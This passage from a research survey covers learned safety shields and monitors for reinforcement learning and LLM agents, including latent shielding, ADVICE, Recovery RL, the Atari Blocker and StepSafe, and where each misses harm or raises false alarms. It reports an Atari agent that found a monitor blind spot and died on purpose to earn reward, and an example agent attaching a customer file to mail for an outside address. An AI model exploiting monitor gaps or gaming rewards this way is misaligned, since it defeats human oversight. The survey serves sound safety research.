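In three of the four tasks, training violations fell by 35% to 45%. In the fourth, which used generated layouts, they fell by only 8%, which is small compared with the variation between agents. Most of the benefit in that task came after training.

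He and colleagues also tested a shield that needs no learning because it uses the simulator's own program to look ahead. It prevented every violation in both grid worlds, in training and in testing. But the agent trained with it earned less reward than the one with the latent shield, and had a world model that predicted the next ten steps less accurately. He and colleagues suggest that an agent that never enters unsafe states has trouble learning to represent them. This would support observing first, but the evidence is a visual comparison of a few imagined sequences.

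They tested the schedule itself only briefly. Over the first 100 episodes in the fixed grid world, agents with the schedule consistently earned more reward than agents whose shield was on from the start. For this comparison, He and colleagues didn't report violations, so the results don't show how much harm the unshielded episodes added. They also tested only one schedule and left comparing different schedules to later work.

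The system may also log blocked actions incorrectly. In the published pseudocode, it stores the action the agent proposed with the state that followed the shield's replacement action. If the software does the same, the world model learns to predict the replacement's outcome for the blocked action. Blocked actions would gradually come to look safe, as a fast turn would if the log paired it with the outcome of braking.

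Recent shields still rely on learned models. In *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues combine a learned linear model of the system's motion with a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a system inside a safe region. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also collects data first, sampling transitions before the agent trains under the shield.

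### ADVICE

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (2024; published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues completely separate observing from blocking. They tested their method, ADVICE, on a simulated car that uses distance sensors to find its way among obstacles, with each episode ending if the car collides. The car first drives for 1,000 episodes without a shield, and the shield then learns from that record.

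ADVICE labels few of the recorded actions. It labels an action unsafe if a crash follows immediately, and safe if the action reaches a goal or is the first of an episode. It treats all other actions as inconclusive and does not use them to separate safe from unsafe. When the warehouse robot hits a shelf several steps after a fast turn, ADVICE labels only the last action before the impact, whereas a safety critic would also label the turn.

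An autoencoder then arranges the labelled examples. This is a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and reconstructs the input on the other side. The middle layer in ADVICE holds two numbers, so each combination of state and action becomes a point on a plane. For any two labelled examples, training also reduces a contrastive loss,

L = y · d² + (1 − y) · max(0, m − d²),

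where d is the distance between the two points, y is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise, and m is a margin. The loss draws examples with the same label together. It pushes examples with different labels apart until their squared distance reaches m.

To judge a new action, the shield finds the five nearest labelled points and allows the action if at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4. If the action fails this test, the shield tries a range of alternatives and chooses the passing one that the agent values most. If none passes, the shield allows the original action.

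K can vary between 3 and 5. After each episode, ADVICE compares μ_r, the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a crash, with μ_d, the share of the last 25. K rises by one if μ_r is above μ_d + σ_d and falls by one if μ_r is below μ_d − σ_d, where σ_d = √(μ_d(1 − μ_d)). If 3 of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash, the upper limit is about 0.44, so two crashes in the last 3 episodes would raise K and make the shield stricter, but one would not.

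Read literally, the rule hardly ever makes the shield more lenient, because μ_r can't be below zero and the lower limit is above zero only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash. But in an example run from Bethell and colleagues, K falls when μ_r equals the lower limit, which happens after a period without crashes. The longer window in that run was 10 episodes. K rose after a crash at episode 1,553 and fell again at episode 1,564.

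The algorithm therefore adjusts K in response to misses, which are visible, without any information about false alarms. A period without crashes makes the shield more lenient whether the car was driving well or the shield was blocking far too much. After the switch, the published algorithm changes only K and doesn't retrain the autoencoder. Blocking therefore can't corrupt the autoencoder's training data, but the shield also can't learn from the outcomes of actions that a lower K lets through.

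Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer violations than with competing methods, but their main results start at episode 1,000, with every method's count reset to zero. During the first 1,000 episodes, the car is an ordinary learning agent with no protection, and its crashes appear only as curves in an appendix, without a total. Violations also occur in the second phase, averaging 50 to 58 over 1,000 episodes when Bethell and colleagues varied the lengths of the two windows in a task with random obstacles.

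They also varied the length of the unshielded phase, which He and colleagues had not done. Turning the shield on earlier meant fewer crashes beforehand, but it gave the shield fewer examples to learn from. Crashes fell by less after the switch, and the car reached fewer goals. The comparison covers the 1,000 episodes after each switch, so a car whose shield came on later had also practised for longer, and some of its advantage may come from better driving.

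Another shield in the same experiments shows that a monitor with little experience can also block too little. This shield starts with an empty table, stores every action that led to a crash, and blocks the action if the same situation comes up again. It never blocked anything in any of the tasks, because a state consists of about 32 sensor readings and no combination came up twice.

### Collecting violations where they cost less

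Unshielded learning can take place in a different setting from the one where the monitor will eventually work. Srinivasan and colleagues built their method, SQRL, around this idea. Its first stage can take place in a simulator, with a person present, or with the robot moving slowly. Their simulated four-legged robot trained for 500,000 steps at a target speed of 0.3 metres per second before it had to walk at 0.4. A simulated robot hand practised quarter turns of a cube before it had to turn the cube further.

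The critic already blocks actions in part of this stage. According to the published pseudocode, the agent alternates between two kinds of runs. In one, it takes whatever actions its policy chooses, and these runs train the policy. In the other, the critic filters the policy's actions, and only these runs train the critic. In the unfiltered runs, the agent therefore carries out actions the critic would reject, and sometimes fails as a result, but the critic doesn't learn from those outcomes. SQRL partly makes up for this by choosing actions just below the critic's threshold in the filtered runs, which provides evidence near the boundary between allowed and blocked actions.

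Srinivasan and colleagues encountered the problem that He and colleagues had described as possible. Early in training, their critic predicted that most actions would fail and wrongly rejected most of the safe actions that would have led to more reward. They therefore changed the critic's recursion to take the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy, although in theory it should come from the filtered one. As a result, the critic estimates the risk of the agent acting without the filter, while the agent it monitors acts with it.

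The pessimism also faded with further training. In the walking task, a version whose critic kept learning online earned considerably more reward in the second stage than one without online training, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to a less pessimistic critic. A critic that filters its own data can therefore correct some false alarms, presumably because it lets similar actions through. Some false alarms remained, however. In the cube task, the filtered agent dropped the cube less often than an unfiltered one but also performed worse, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to too much caution.

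They prove that the second stage stays within the risk limit, provided that the first stage's data cover every state and action that comes up later. This requirement is a form of the overlap condition, and a filter in the first stage makes it harder to meet.

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) collected violations without a monitor, using simple programs designed to cause accidents. In the navigation tasks, a program placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper must lift one block without toppling the others, the program moved the gripper towards the block and added random noise when it got close.

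The amount of staged harm varied by task. In 20,000 steps each, the block-lifting data contained 363 violating states and the data for a maze seen through images contained 3,466. Thananjeyan and colleagues also used a real surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Its training data contained 649 violating states in 6,000 steps.

A safety critic and a recovery policy, the backup policy in this method, learn from these data. The agent then starts on its task, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold. The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn during this stage.

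Recovery RL keeps two logs, so it doesn't have to decide where to record a replaced action. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes a fast turn and the recovery policy brakes instead. The critic's log pairs braking with the safe halt that followed, so the critic doesn't learn from that halt that fast turns are safe. The log for the agent's policy relabels the braking as the proposed fast turn and pairs it with the same halt. This second record correctly describes what happens when the robot proposes a fast turn under the monitor, although it is false as a description of the warehouse itself. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block-lifting task.

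They also tested the critic and the recovery policy without the staged data, and then without further learning after the switch. In the block-lifting task, performance was much worse without the staged data but fell only a little without the later learning. Using 1,000 staged steps worked about as well as using 20,000, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000. If violations were as common in the smaller sample as in the full one, those 1,000 steps contained about 18 violating states.

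Staged accidents may differ from the ones the agent would cause itself. For example, a program that drives straight at the nearest shelf provides little information about taking a corner too fast. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the recovery policy was already in control in more than 95% of violations in the block-lifting task, so the critic had usually noticed the danger, though sometimes too late. In the experiment with the real robot, the recovery policy wasn't in control during any of the violations. They conclude that the critic's quality was the limiting factor in that experiment, but they don't test whether the staged data were the reason.

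### The harm during observation

Observing first allows harm to happen before the monitor starts blocking. This problem is greatest with SMARLA, a monitor for deep reinforcement learning agents that predicts safety violations but never blocks an action. Every SMARLA prediction can be checked against what happened next, so its false alarms remain measurable for as long as it runs. But it prevents harm only if a person or another system responds to its warnings. If that response stops the agent, no one can observe whether the predicted violation would have happened, just as with an automatic block.

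The methods that do switch to blocking report their harm unevenly.

| Method | First stage | Blocking in the first stage | Harm reported for the first stage | Harm reported after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shielding | 10 grid-world or 60 driving episodes | None | Included in the training totals | Included in the training totals |
| ADVICE | 1,000 episodes | None | Curves only | About 50 to 58 violations per 1,000 episodes in one task |
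| SQRL | 50,000 to 1 million steps | In the runs the critic learns from | Curves only | Falls about 1% of the time in navigation and 5% in walking |
| Recovery RL | 6,000 to 20,000 staged steps | None | 363 to 3,466 violating states | Mostly curves |

Only Thananjeyan and colleagues report separate violation counts for the first stage, and they exclude these from their main result. That result is that, in simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of completed tasks to violations is 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's. The comparison is still fair to the other methods that use a safety critic, since they received the same data. A designer who needs to account for every collision would have to add those from the first stage.

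How much accidents during observation matter depends on where they happen. Collisions in a simulator waste only computing time. The surgical robot made real contacts, although the experimenters controlled when and how they occurred. A warehouse could send its robot into foam shelves at walking pace, but this would show little about braking at full speed. Moving accidents to a less harmful setting works best if that setting resembles the real one. Bethell and colleagues had some success training a shield among randomly placed obstacles and then using it in a task where the obstacles formed a fixed wall. The shield cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes.

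For agents that learn in the place where they will work, He and colleagues provide the clearest figures because their totals include the unshielded episodes. In the fixed grid world, an agent that observed first had 1,262 violations over all of training, compared with 2,306 for an agent that never had a shield. To justify the delay, observing first would also have to do better than blocking from the first episode. He and colleagues trained agents that way too, but published only those agents' rewards, not their violations.

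## Blocking from the start and learning from a supervisor's judgement

In the grid world of He and colleagues, a violation meant stepping on a red square, so an agent could commit more than a thousand while it learned. If a single violation could kill someone, an observe-only phase is unacceptable, because the monitor would be learning from deaths. The labels then have to come from someone who can recognise danger before it causes harm. In the warehouse, a supervisor could watch the robot approach a shelf and stop it when the turn looks too fast. The log then contains the supervisor's verdict rather than a collision, and a monitor can learn to predict it.

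In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues developed this approach for reinforcement learning. They doubt that a simulator could replace the supervisor in tasks involving people, because it is hard to simulate how people would change their behaviour in response to an AI system. Training the agent to copy human demonstrations would give it a safer start, but any deviation from the demonstrations could still be unsafe, and further learning could bring dangerous behaviour back.

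### The human oversight phase and the Blocker

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive is allowed to go too slowly, but it is never allowed to hit a pedestrian. Their method has three steps.

1. A new agent starts playing a video game, which runs slowly enough for a person to follow. For 4.5 hours, the person watches every frame and blocks any catastrophic action before it takes effect. A safe action replaces it, and the agent receives a penalty. The system stores each state and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked it.
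2. The game pauses while the researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions from these records.
3. The Blocker takes over, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays on permanently, in case the agent explores at random or forgets what it has learned.

Saunders and colleagues wanted the Blocker to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. In latent shielding, the threshold moved the other way, so the shield became stricter during training.

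They tested the method on three Atari games. Nothing in these games is truly catastrophic, so in each one they chose an event that the agent had to avoid.

| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
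| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong, the Blocker learned from about 120 labelled catastrophes, none of which happened. Collecting as many examples in an observe-only phase would have meant letting all 120 happen.

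The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents whose designs it had not been trained on, including an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues don't report how often any Blocker stopped a harmless action. They infer from the agents' good scores that blocking did not interfere with learning.

### Penalties without blocking

A comparison agent received the same kind of penalties but was no longer blocked after the oversight phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward and penalty to one point, which weakened the penalty. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to fall towards zero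 in any of the games. It also learned more slowly than the blocked agent and earned less reward.

Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its new data contain no examples of the penalty there. Under the Blocker, the agent still proposed a catastrophic move 0.012 times per episode while it kept learning and 0.003 times after they switched learning off. When they made the agent always choose its preferred action, the rate was zero with learning off but 0.079 with learning on, so random exploration can't explain the catastrophes. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

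The Blocker avoids this problem because its training ends before it takes over. A monitor that keeps training on recent data could forget in the same way, unless it also keeps its old examples.

### The misses that the Road Runner agent found

In Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote and collects points. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level, where it earns more than it can on the harder second level. Reinforcement learning agents tend to discover this trick and die on purpose.

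An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing so, and deaths stayed rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker allowed it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

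Saunders and colleagues then searched the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes. After 20 minutes of corrections and a new round of training, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The human supervisors' mistakes therefore seem to have caused most of the deaths.

A miss that is rare at first can become a serious problem when the agent is learning. If the Blocker fails to block a dangerous action that earns reward, the agent will repeat it. The warehouse robot could likewise keep cutting a corner that the monitor wrongly classified as safe if doing so saved time.

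### The cost of the supervisor's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with the formula

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and 120 examples were enough. This comes to about four and a half hours.

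The supervisor needed little time because the agent played so badly at first. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the penalty and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent can walk off ledges in many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate that the supervisor would need at least a year. They conclude that the method, as they built it, would not scale to more complex environments.

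Blocking can make examples scarce. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, under the first of its three barriers. After the person had blocked it from shooting that barrier, the agent stayed to the barrier's left to avoid the penalty and didn't go near the other two for many episodes. The researchers estimated that waiting for it to go near them would take about 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

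One remedy they propose is an agent that seeks out catastrophes, much like the accident-causing programs in Recovery RL. If the supervisor blocks reliably, this agent would provide examples without causing accidents. They also propose calling the supervisor only when the agent approaches unfamiliar or dangerous situations, but then the system that decides when to call must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

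### Catastrophes avoidable at the last moment

Supervision is easier in all three games because Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that they call locally avoidable, which means that a change of course just before the event prevents it. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up right before it would enter the forbidden zone. Losing a point is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the danger is obvious it is too late to save the ball.

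They made this choice so that the overseer would only have to notice an imminent catastrophe and know one action that averts it, and wouldn't need to be good at the game. To prevent lost points, the overseer would have needed to understand which moves lead to trouble much later.

The choice also means that the supervisor doesn't have to assume a continuation policy. If the robot is centimetres from the shelf and still moving, it will hit the shelf whoever takes control next. But to judge a fast turn four steps earlier, the supervisor has to predict how the agent will act, which changes as the agent learns.

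Real tasks contain both kinds of danger, and Saunders and colleagues expect their method to be more useful for the locally avoidable kind. The method also requires an environment that is slow enough, or can be slowed enough, for a person to react.

### What the label means

Each proposed action in the supervisor's log has a label, whether or not the agent carried it out. This avoids the gaps that selective labels leave, but only because the label records the supervisor's judgement instead of whether the action caused harm. The Blocker therefore estimates the probability that the supervisor would block the action, although the designer wants the probability that it would cause harm.

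Suppose a supervisor had judged the 1,000 actions in the earlier log, of which 39 were harmful. The supervisor blocks 120 actions, including 38 of the harmful ones. A monitor that copies every decision matches all the labels in a held-out test, so it appears to make no mistakes. But 82 of its 120 blocks are false alarms copied from the supervisor. As with an automatic monitor's blocks, nothing in the log identifies these false alarms, although simulating the blocked actions might. If the monitor's threshold is set low to avoid misses, it adds further false alarms, which would show up in the test as disagreements with the supervisor's labels.

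This method can work very well if the supervisor is always right, as *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proved for an algorithm called SABRE. The designer supplies a set of possible safety rules, and the algorithm discards every rule that contradicts one of the supervisor's answers. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under all the remaining rules. It uses these allowed actions to reach places where the remaining rules disagree, and the supervisor answers questions about those places after the episode.

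For example, suppose the rules for a turn differ only in the speed limit, and the supervisor has said that 1.8 metres per second is safe and 2.4 is not. At first, the robot may not turn faster than 1.8. It drives up to the corner at a permitted speed, and the supervisor later says whether a turn at 2.0 would have been safe there. If so, the robot may turn at 2.0 from then on. This corrects an unnecessary block without anyone trying the blocked action.

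SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training, and its final policy is very likely to be close to the best safe one. Both results require that the supervisor's answers are correct, that the designer's set of rules includes the true one, and that the agent has a policy known to be safe everywhere, such as standing still.

Human interventions are often less reliable than this. In a study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, and the method includes a separate model that predicts when they will. Neither study asked people to guard against catastrophes, where they might be more consistent. But a monitor trained on interventions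 like these would partly learn to recognise a lack of progress rather than danger.

### Reading meaning into the absence of intervention

A supervisor's choice not to intervene also provides information. The Blocker's training data already count every unblocked action as safe. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues took this further in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) with a method called Expert Intervention Learning, which they expanded in a 2021 paper of the same name. An expert watches a robot car and takes the wheel when the car is about to get into trouble. The method trains the car's own policy instead of a separate monitor, but it uses a threshold to separate good actions from bad ones, as a monitor would.

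Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert considers some combinations of state and action "good enough", leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The early part of the robot's drive is therefore labelled good enough, and the last part before the takeover is labelled bad. The expert's actions during the recovery are labelled as examples for the robot to copy. If the warehouse supervisor takes over after 20 steps and the designer labels the last fifth as bad, steps 1 to 16 are good enough and steps 17 to 20 are bad.

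The method learns a score Q(s, a), where a higher value is worse, and a threshold B. A good-enough action must score at most B and a bad one must score more. Training penalises violations of these conditions by

max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for good-enough actions, and max(0, B − Q(s, a)) for bad ones.

In states where the expert was driving, the expert's action must also score lower than any alternative. The robot always chooses the action with the lowest score. In simulated and real driving, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of the expert's driving, about one minute in total.

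Labelling the steps before a takeover as bad helps catch mistakes that become obvious only later. For example, a fast turn at step 17 gets a bad label even if the supervisor doesn't react until step 20. The method also treats the takeover as the end of the robot's episode, so the expert's successful recovery doesn't make the earlier turn look safe.

But the designer has to choose how far back the bad label extends. Extending it too far labels harmless actions as bad, which causes false alarms, while stopping too soon labels the mistake itself as good. A distracted supervisor is a greater problem, because every dangerous action that passes without a takeover is labelled "good enough". A crash reveals the labelling error, but a near miss does not. Some related methods use interventions as a reward signal for the agent instead of as labels for its actions.

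### Agreement between supervisors

When several people make the same kind of decision, a designer can use their agreement as evidence. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) proposed this for cases where the decision hides the outcome. They first train a model to predict the human decision. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of going ahead, they treat people as consistent about it and use the human decision as the missing label. They then correct for the remaining imbalance in the data with weights based on each case's chance of being observed.

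De-Arteaga and colleagues' method fills in labels exactly where overlap fails. It assumes that people who consistently make the same decision are right. Chen and colleagues instead learned from cases on which supervisors disagree.

They tested it on 83,311 referrals to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When call workers decided to investigate, the records showed whether authorities removed the child from the home within the next two years; otherwise, the outcome was unknown. Adding the substitute labels did not change the model's overall accuracy, probably because the workers were rarely close to certain that a call needed no investigation.

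In a second test, De-Arteaga and colleagues altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many calls. A model trained only on observed outcomes did not rate these calls as low-risk, and this error could not be seen in the observed cases. The substitute labels corrected it. The altered data guaranteed that the workers' consistent decisions were correct, so the test shows only that the method works under that condition. De-Arteaga and colleagues left cases where people agree because they share a misconception to future work.

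In the warehouse, if five supervisors all stop turns at 2.4 metres per second, that is some evidence that the speed is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence if all five learned the same overcautious rule in the same training course. The method must also never treat an automatic monitor's own blocks as expert decisions. A monitor with a fixed threshold is perfectly consistent, so all its blocks, including the false alarms, would be labelled "harmful".

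### StepSafe and the timing of an intervention

In recent work, a language model can replace the supervisor. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for agents that use large language models to carry out tasks by calling software tools, moving data and sending messages. Before each action, the monitor reads the task, the history and the proposed action. It then gives its reasoning and chooses whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the agent.

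The training data are recorded sequences of agent actions, called trajectories. Because the recordings already exist, the monitor can practise stopping an agent without losing data or causing new harm. Each unsafe trajectory has three landmarks.

- The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible.
- The boundary is the step that breaks the rules.
- The last preventable step is the latest one at which an intervention still prevents the harm.

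Suppose an agent has to send a sales report to a colleague. The signal comes at step 3, when the agent looks up an outside address unrelated to the task. It crosses the boundary at step 5, when it attaches a customer file to a draft for that address. Step 6, when it sends the message, is the last preventable step. An "unsafe" label alone would not indicate when the monitor should act.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, placed these landmarks after reading each complete trajectory, so unlike the overseer in the Atari games, it had seen how each one ended. A second model checked each label using only what was visible at the labelled step. Luna's labels are still judgements, and its instructions were to count an attempted irreversible action as harm even if the recording showed that the attempt failed.

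The landmarks determine how many points the monitor earns for each decision.

| Point in the trajectory | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe trajectory | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal to just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if the harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
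| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

During training, the monitor produces several responses to the same step, and each is compared with the average score of the others. If the four responses at step 4 of the example are one "continue", two "ask" and one "stop", "continue" scores 1.83 points below the average of the others, each "ask" 0.83 above and "stop" 0.17 above. A mistake at step 6 doesn't affect the credit for letting step 1 through. Steps that need an intervention are rare, so Gu and colleagues give them the same total weight as the safe steps.

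They also use the monitor's false alarms, which could not be identified from the Atari log. The system collects cases in which the monitor intervened at a step labelled safe. When similar mistakes recur, the monitor writes a rule that explains when such an action is harmless. The system keeps the rule only if it clears at least half of a sample of these false alarms and none of up to five similar violations. A copy of the monitor that is given the rules then teaches the version without them.

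Before this step, training the monitor on explanations of violations had reduced the share of safe trajectories it left undisturbed from 79.1% to 77.1%. With the rules, that share rose to 80.0%, but missed violations also rose, from 20.4% to 21.3%. However, a false alarm here means that the monitor disagreed with the labels. If the labeller was too cautious about some kind of action, the monitor learned the same caution.

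Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of the monitor on 4,033 trajectories from five benchmarks. They compared it with other monitors, including StepGuard, which also judges single steps, and ShieldAgent, which judges whole trajectories. They also gave their monitor's instructions to general-purpose language models.

| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories not stopped in time | Safe trajectories interrupted |
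|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |

The smaller version improves on StepGuard in both respects. The larger version performs almost exactly like GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that labelled its training data, when Luna judges each step without seeing the rest. This may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the monitor had learned Luna's judgement, including its mistakes. The larger version still lets more than a fifth of the violations through, which is far too many where one catastrophe is unacceptable.

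Luna also placed the landmarks in the test data, so the test partly measures agreement with Luna. Gu and colleagues checked these landmarks against the benchmarks' own labels of "safe" and "unsafe". For 12 of 14 monitors, the share of violations caught in time was within 2.3 percentage points of the share caught at all. This suggests that the landmarks were not systematically too early, but it doesn't show that each one was placed correctly.

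### Clinicians' estimates of outcomes that nobody saw

A large medical study tested how well experts agree about outcomes nobody observed. Many patients are in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors often withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody finds out whether the doctors were right. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 patients who had died after such a decision or after another failure that may have followed limited treatment (*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 2025). Three or four specialists examined each case, including scans and recordings of brain activity, and separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive with continued treatment.

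The specialists disagreed about whether the chance was below 1% for 48% of patients. They all put it below 1% for another 36%, and at 1% or more for the remaining 16%. They typically described themselves as very certain of their estimates, even for patients they disagreed about.

They disagreed more often when the threshold was lower. They were split on 26% of patients at a threshold of 5%, and on 13% at a threshold of 10%. Most estimates were very low, so a strict threshold left many on either side. A safety monitor for severe harm also needs a strict threshold, and supervisors may agree that a risk is small but disagree on whether it exceeds that threshold.

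The specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Specialists from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere. Supervisors who share a workplace may therefore also share its habits, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

These judgements also took a lot of time. Elmer and colleagues needed 1,032 hours of specialists' time for 4,381 estimates, about 14 minutes each, compared with 0.8 seconds per frame in Pong. Recognising that a paddle is about to cross a line is much easier than predicting a recovery that would take days. The warehouse supervisor's task would be more like the one in Pong when the robot is about to touch the shelf, and more like the doctors' when judging where a turn might lead.

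*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* trained prediction models on nearly all of these estimates, together with the outcomes of 1,068 patients whose recovery or lack of it was known. Training tied some models more closely than others to the specialists' estimates, and it also gave known bad outcomes more weight in those models.

| Influence of the specialists' estimates | Ranking of known cases (higher is better) | Error on known cases (lower is better) | Average distance from the specialists on hidden cases |
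|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who recovered above one who didn't. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a model that always predicted 50% would have an error of 0.25. The model that followed the specialists most closely had a higher error than that on patients with known outcomes, because it predicted too few recoveries. Yet all three models ranked these patients about equally well.

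For patients whose outcomes were hidden, the model trained without the specialists' estimates differed from those estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and usually predicted a better chance of recovery. The specialists may have been right, since they had seen scans and brain recordings that the model lacked, or they may have been too pessimistic. The study warns that their estimates are not the true outcomes, and no further data about these patients could show whether they were too pessimistic. A designer who tests a monitor only on executed actions has a similar problem, because the monitor may rank those actions well even if its scores for blocked actions are inaccurate.

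## Blocking while letting some doubtful actions through

The most direct way to test a monitor's scores for actions it would block is to let a few of them go ahead. When the warehouse monitor flags a fast turn, the system could draw a random number and let the robot make the turn one time in ten. The log would then contain some real outcomes for flagged turns. The robot would brake the other nine times, so the monitor would still prevent most of the collisions it predicts. Because the draw doesn't depend on how dangerous a turn is, the released turns would be a fair sample of all flagged turns, and overlap would hold.

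Random release makes observing and blocking two ends of a scale. A release rate of 100% is an observe-only phase, and a rate of zero is an intervening phase in which false alarms may never be corrected. At any rate in between, the monitor prevents some harm and still learns from the flagged actions it releases.

### What random release costs

Let e be the release rate and H the number of flagged actions that would cause harm. Each of these goes ahead with probability e, so the expected cost is eH harms. If the designer sees X harms among the released actions, the estimate of H is X/e, because each released action stands for 1/e flagged ones. The variance of X is He(1 − e), and dividing X by e divides its variance by e². The estimate therefore has a standard deviation of

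√(H(1 − e)/e).

In the earlier log of 1,000 actions, the monitor blocked 100, of which 30 would have caused harm.

| Release rate | Expected harms | Typical error in the estimate of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 24 |
| 10% | 3 | 16 |
| 20% | 6 | 11 |
| 50% | 15 | 5.5 |

At a rate of 10%, the estimate is too rough to distinguish 20 harmful actions from 40. There is also a 4% chance that none of the 30 goes ahead, in which case the estimate is zero. Dividing the observed harms by the share of actions the system actually released, instead of by e, reduces the typical error from 16 to about 14.

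A longer log improves the estimate only because more harm has occurred. As a share of H, the typical error is √((1 − e)/(eH)), where eH is the expected number of harms. At low release rates, the relative error is more than 50% with 3 harms, about 20% with 25, and about 10% with 100, no matter how many actions the monitor flags.

Releasing flagged actions causes less harm when the goal is to find false alarms than when it is to measure harm. If the system releases 300 flagged actions of one kind and none causes harm, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk of harm from an action of that kind is below 1%. If the true risk is 0.1%, releasing 300 such actions causes 0.3 harms on average.

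The release rate can also vary with the score. Suppose the scores are roughly right and the designer accepts a fixed number of expected harms. Releasing every flagged action at the same rate then gives the most precise count of harmful actions. The most precise count of false alarms comes from a rate proportional to √((1 − p)/p), where p is the action's risk. At that rate, the system releases an action with a 10% risk nine times as often as one with a 90% risk. In either case, the log has to include each action's release rate, e, so that training can weight each released action by 1/e.

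Random release would also correct the wrongful block on the aisle from the earlier example, which had a true risk of 3% but 2 collisions in its first 20 turns. Another 50 turns would produce 1.5 collisions on average, which would bring the estimate down to the 5% limit. With a release rate of 10%, the robot would have to propose about 500 turns to complete those 50.

Releasing flagged actions individually is not enough if the label should reflect what the agent would do without the monitor. A fast turn may lead to two more flagged actions, and if the system releases each action with a 10% chance, it will release all three only once in 1,000 times. The designer can instead decide at random, once per episode, whether to release every flagged action in it. Latent shielding did something similar on a fixed schedule, leaving the shield off in some episodes.

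### The default for unfamiliar actions

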